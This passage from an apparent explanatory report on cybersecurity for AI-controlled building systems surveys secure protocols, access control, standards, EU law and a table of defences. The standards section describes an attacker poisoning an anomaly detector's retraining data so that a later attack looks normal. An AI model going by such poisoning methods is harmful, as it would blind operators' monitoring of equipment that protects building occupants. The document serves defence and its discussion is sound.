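An authenticated message carries a short code that the sender calculates from its contents and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation. If someone has changed a reading from 1,000 ppm to 700 ppm on the way, the codes don't match and the receiver rejects the message. Help Net Security notes that some building systems still use older versions of two common protocols, BACnet and Modbus, that have neither encryption nor authentication. Anyone who reaches such a network can send a false reading that looks real.

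BACnet Secure Connect adds TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. Each device has a certificate that proves it belongs to the network, and messages normally travel through a central hub. TLS protects each connection to the hub separately, so an intruder who took over the hub could still alter readings there. Somebody also has to issue the certificates and renew them before they expire.

KNX Secure has two parts. KNX IP Secure protects traffic on the building's computer network, and KNX Data Secure protects messages all the way from one device to another, including on the KNX cable. Data Secure would have stopped Cash and colleagues from changing the temperature readings, but their equipment could still have blocked the messages. A controller could then keep relying on the last reading it received, so it needs a time limit after which it stops using that reading.

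Neither protocol protects against sensor spoofing or an intruder who has taken over a genuine device. Messages from older sensors that connect through a gateway are unprotected until they reach the gateway.

There seems to be no reliable public count of buildings that use either protocol. Adoption is probably slow, because building equipment stays in use for decades and an owner may have to replace controllers to get the secure version. Help Net Security reports that operators tend to put off even ordinary software updates as long as a system works.

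### Who can reach the controls

Basic access control would probably have stopped more of the 2026 intruders than any defence designed for AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies advised operators in November to take controllers off the public internet, change default passwords, separate building equipment from business networks and restrict which devices may change settings. They also recommended a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't steal, and backups that operators test and store offline. The evidence for these steps is the record of how intruders got in, and nobody has compared similar buildings with and without these protections.

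Separating networks, or segmentation, keeps an attacker with a stolen office password from getting direct access to the boilers. Dividing the building system itself also helps, for example by putting the CO2 sensors and the door counters on separate segments.

Cloud-based AI complicates this because it needs the building's data. CISA recommends that the building push data out to the AI system, so the AI system has no standing connection into the building's network. That works well for forecasting or fault-finding. A cloud controller also has to send setpoints back. The BMS can collect these from an intermediate server and reject any outside fixed limits. A compromised supplier could then still choose a poor setpoint within the limits, but couldn't browse the building's network.

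Contractors need access to do their work, but the intruders at the blood bank got in through a contractor. Help Net Security advises owners to limit who can connect remotely and keep a record of every outside session. Owners can also turn on a contractor's access for a particular job and turn it off afterwards. According to MeriTalk, Ireland's cybersecurity centre warned that accepting connections only from a contractor's known network addresses should be a temporary measure. An intruder inside the contractor's network would connect from one of those addresses.

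None of these protections stops an insider with legitimate access. Requiring a second person to approve changes to alarm limits or training records would make an insider attack harder, but would also slow maintenance.

### Guidance and standards

The US standards institute NIST published the current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no requirements for buildings, but one of its warnings applies directly to them. Operators of industrial equipment often retrain their attack detectors to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector treats the later attack as normal. The taxonomy recommends cleaning training data, recording where it came from and using training methods that tolerate some false data points.

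CISA's guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is also voluntary and is meant for operators of critical infrastructure. Besides the fallback and data-flow advice, it recommends that owners list their AI components, log those components' inputs and outputs, and test new systems away from live equipment. It also strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, and engineers also apply it to buildings. It has separate parts for equipment owners, service contractors and manufacturers. The owner divides the system into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them, called conduits. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for accidental or casual misuse, to 4, for attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. The series also requires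 that a control system be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state, such as the minimum opening for a damper, if an attack prevents normal operation. The standards bind a company only when a contract or a law refers to them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) binds manufacturers of almost any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists programmable controllers, gateways and production-line sensors among the products covered, even if they connect only through another device. Products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Depending on the risk, they must also control access, record changes and protect data, commands and settings from unauthorised modification. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann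 FitzGerald's legal briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. This should produce better records of attacks on building equipment, although they won't include false readings that everyone blames on a faulty sensor.

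The law requires stricter assessment for products it lists as "important" or "critical". The lists include routers, operating systems and smart-meter gateways but don't name heating or ventilation controllers. Some building products may still qualify because of what they contain or do. EnOcean, which makes wireless building sensors, classed some of its products as important and none as critical. The law does little for equipment already installed, and it doesn't require owners to set a minimum airflow.

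The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including measures against poisoned data and adversarial inputs where appropriate. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or of critical infrastructure such as the supply of heating or electricity. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* narrowed the definition of "safety component". The definition excludes software used only for convenience, automation or better performance, with no bearing on safety, and includes software whose failure would endanger health.

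An energy-saving controller in an ordinary office is therefore probably not high-risk. A controller that keeps a care home cool in a heatwave could well count as a safety component, but to be high-risk it would also have to belong to one of the regulated products or kinds of infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* stresses that the European Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once. The examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance include a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk, and software that forecasts electricity demand, which isn't. None of the examples concerns ventilation inside a building.

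The rules for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. AI built into machinery will mostly follow the machinery rules instead. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Matching protections to attacks

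The table shows how well each protection works at the four places where an attacker can falsify data, and which attackers each one hinders most. The table includes sensor shielding and protected training records, which guard against particular kinds of attack.

| Protection | Air or scene at the sensor | Sensor electronics | Network or BMS | Training data or model | Attackers it hinders most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
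| Minimum and maximum airflow, fixed at the damper | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | All four, unless an insider moves the stop |
| Bounds on setpoints | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the intruder can't change them | Limits harm | Supplier, remote intruder |
| Limits on speed of change | Helps against brief attacks | Helps against brief attacks | Helps against brief attacks | Reduces wear | Person near the sensor |
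| Independent alarm or cut-out | Helps if placed elsewhere | Helps if built differently | Helps | Helps | Remote intruder, supplier, person near the sensor |
| Return to a fixed timetable | Helps if readings conflict | Helps if readings conflict | Helps if readings conflict | Helps if someone notices bad control | Person near the sensor, supplier |
| Safety filter using the same sensors | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits harm | Supplier |
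| Authenticated messages | No effect | No effect | Protects messages in transit | No effect | Remote intruder without keys |
| Separate networks and restricted access | No effect | No effect | Helps | Protects stored records | Remote intruder, contractor |
| Sensor shielding and filters | Little effect | Helps partly | No effect | No effect | Person near the sensor |
| Protected training records | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if the records were true when stored | Remote intruder, insider |
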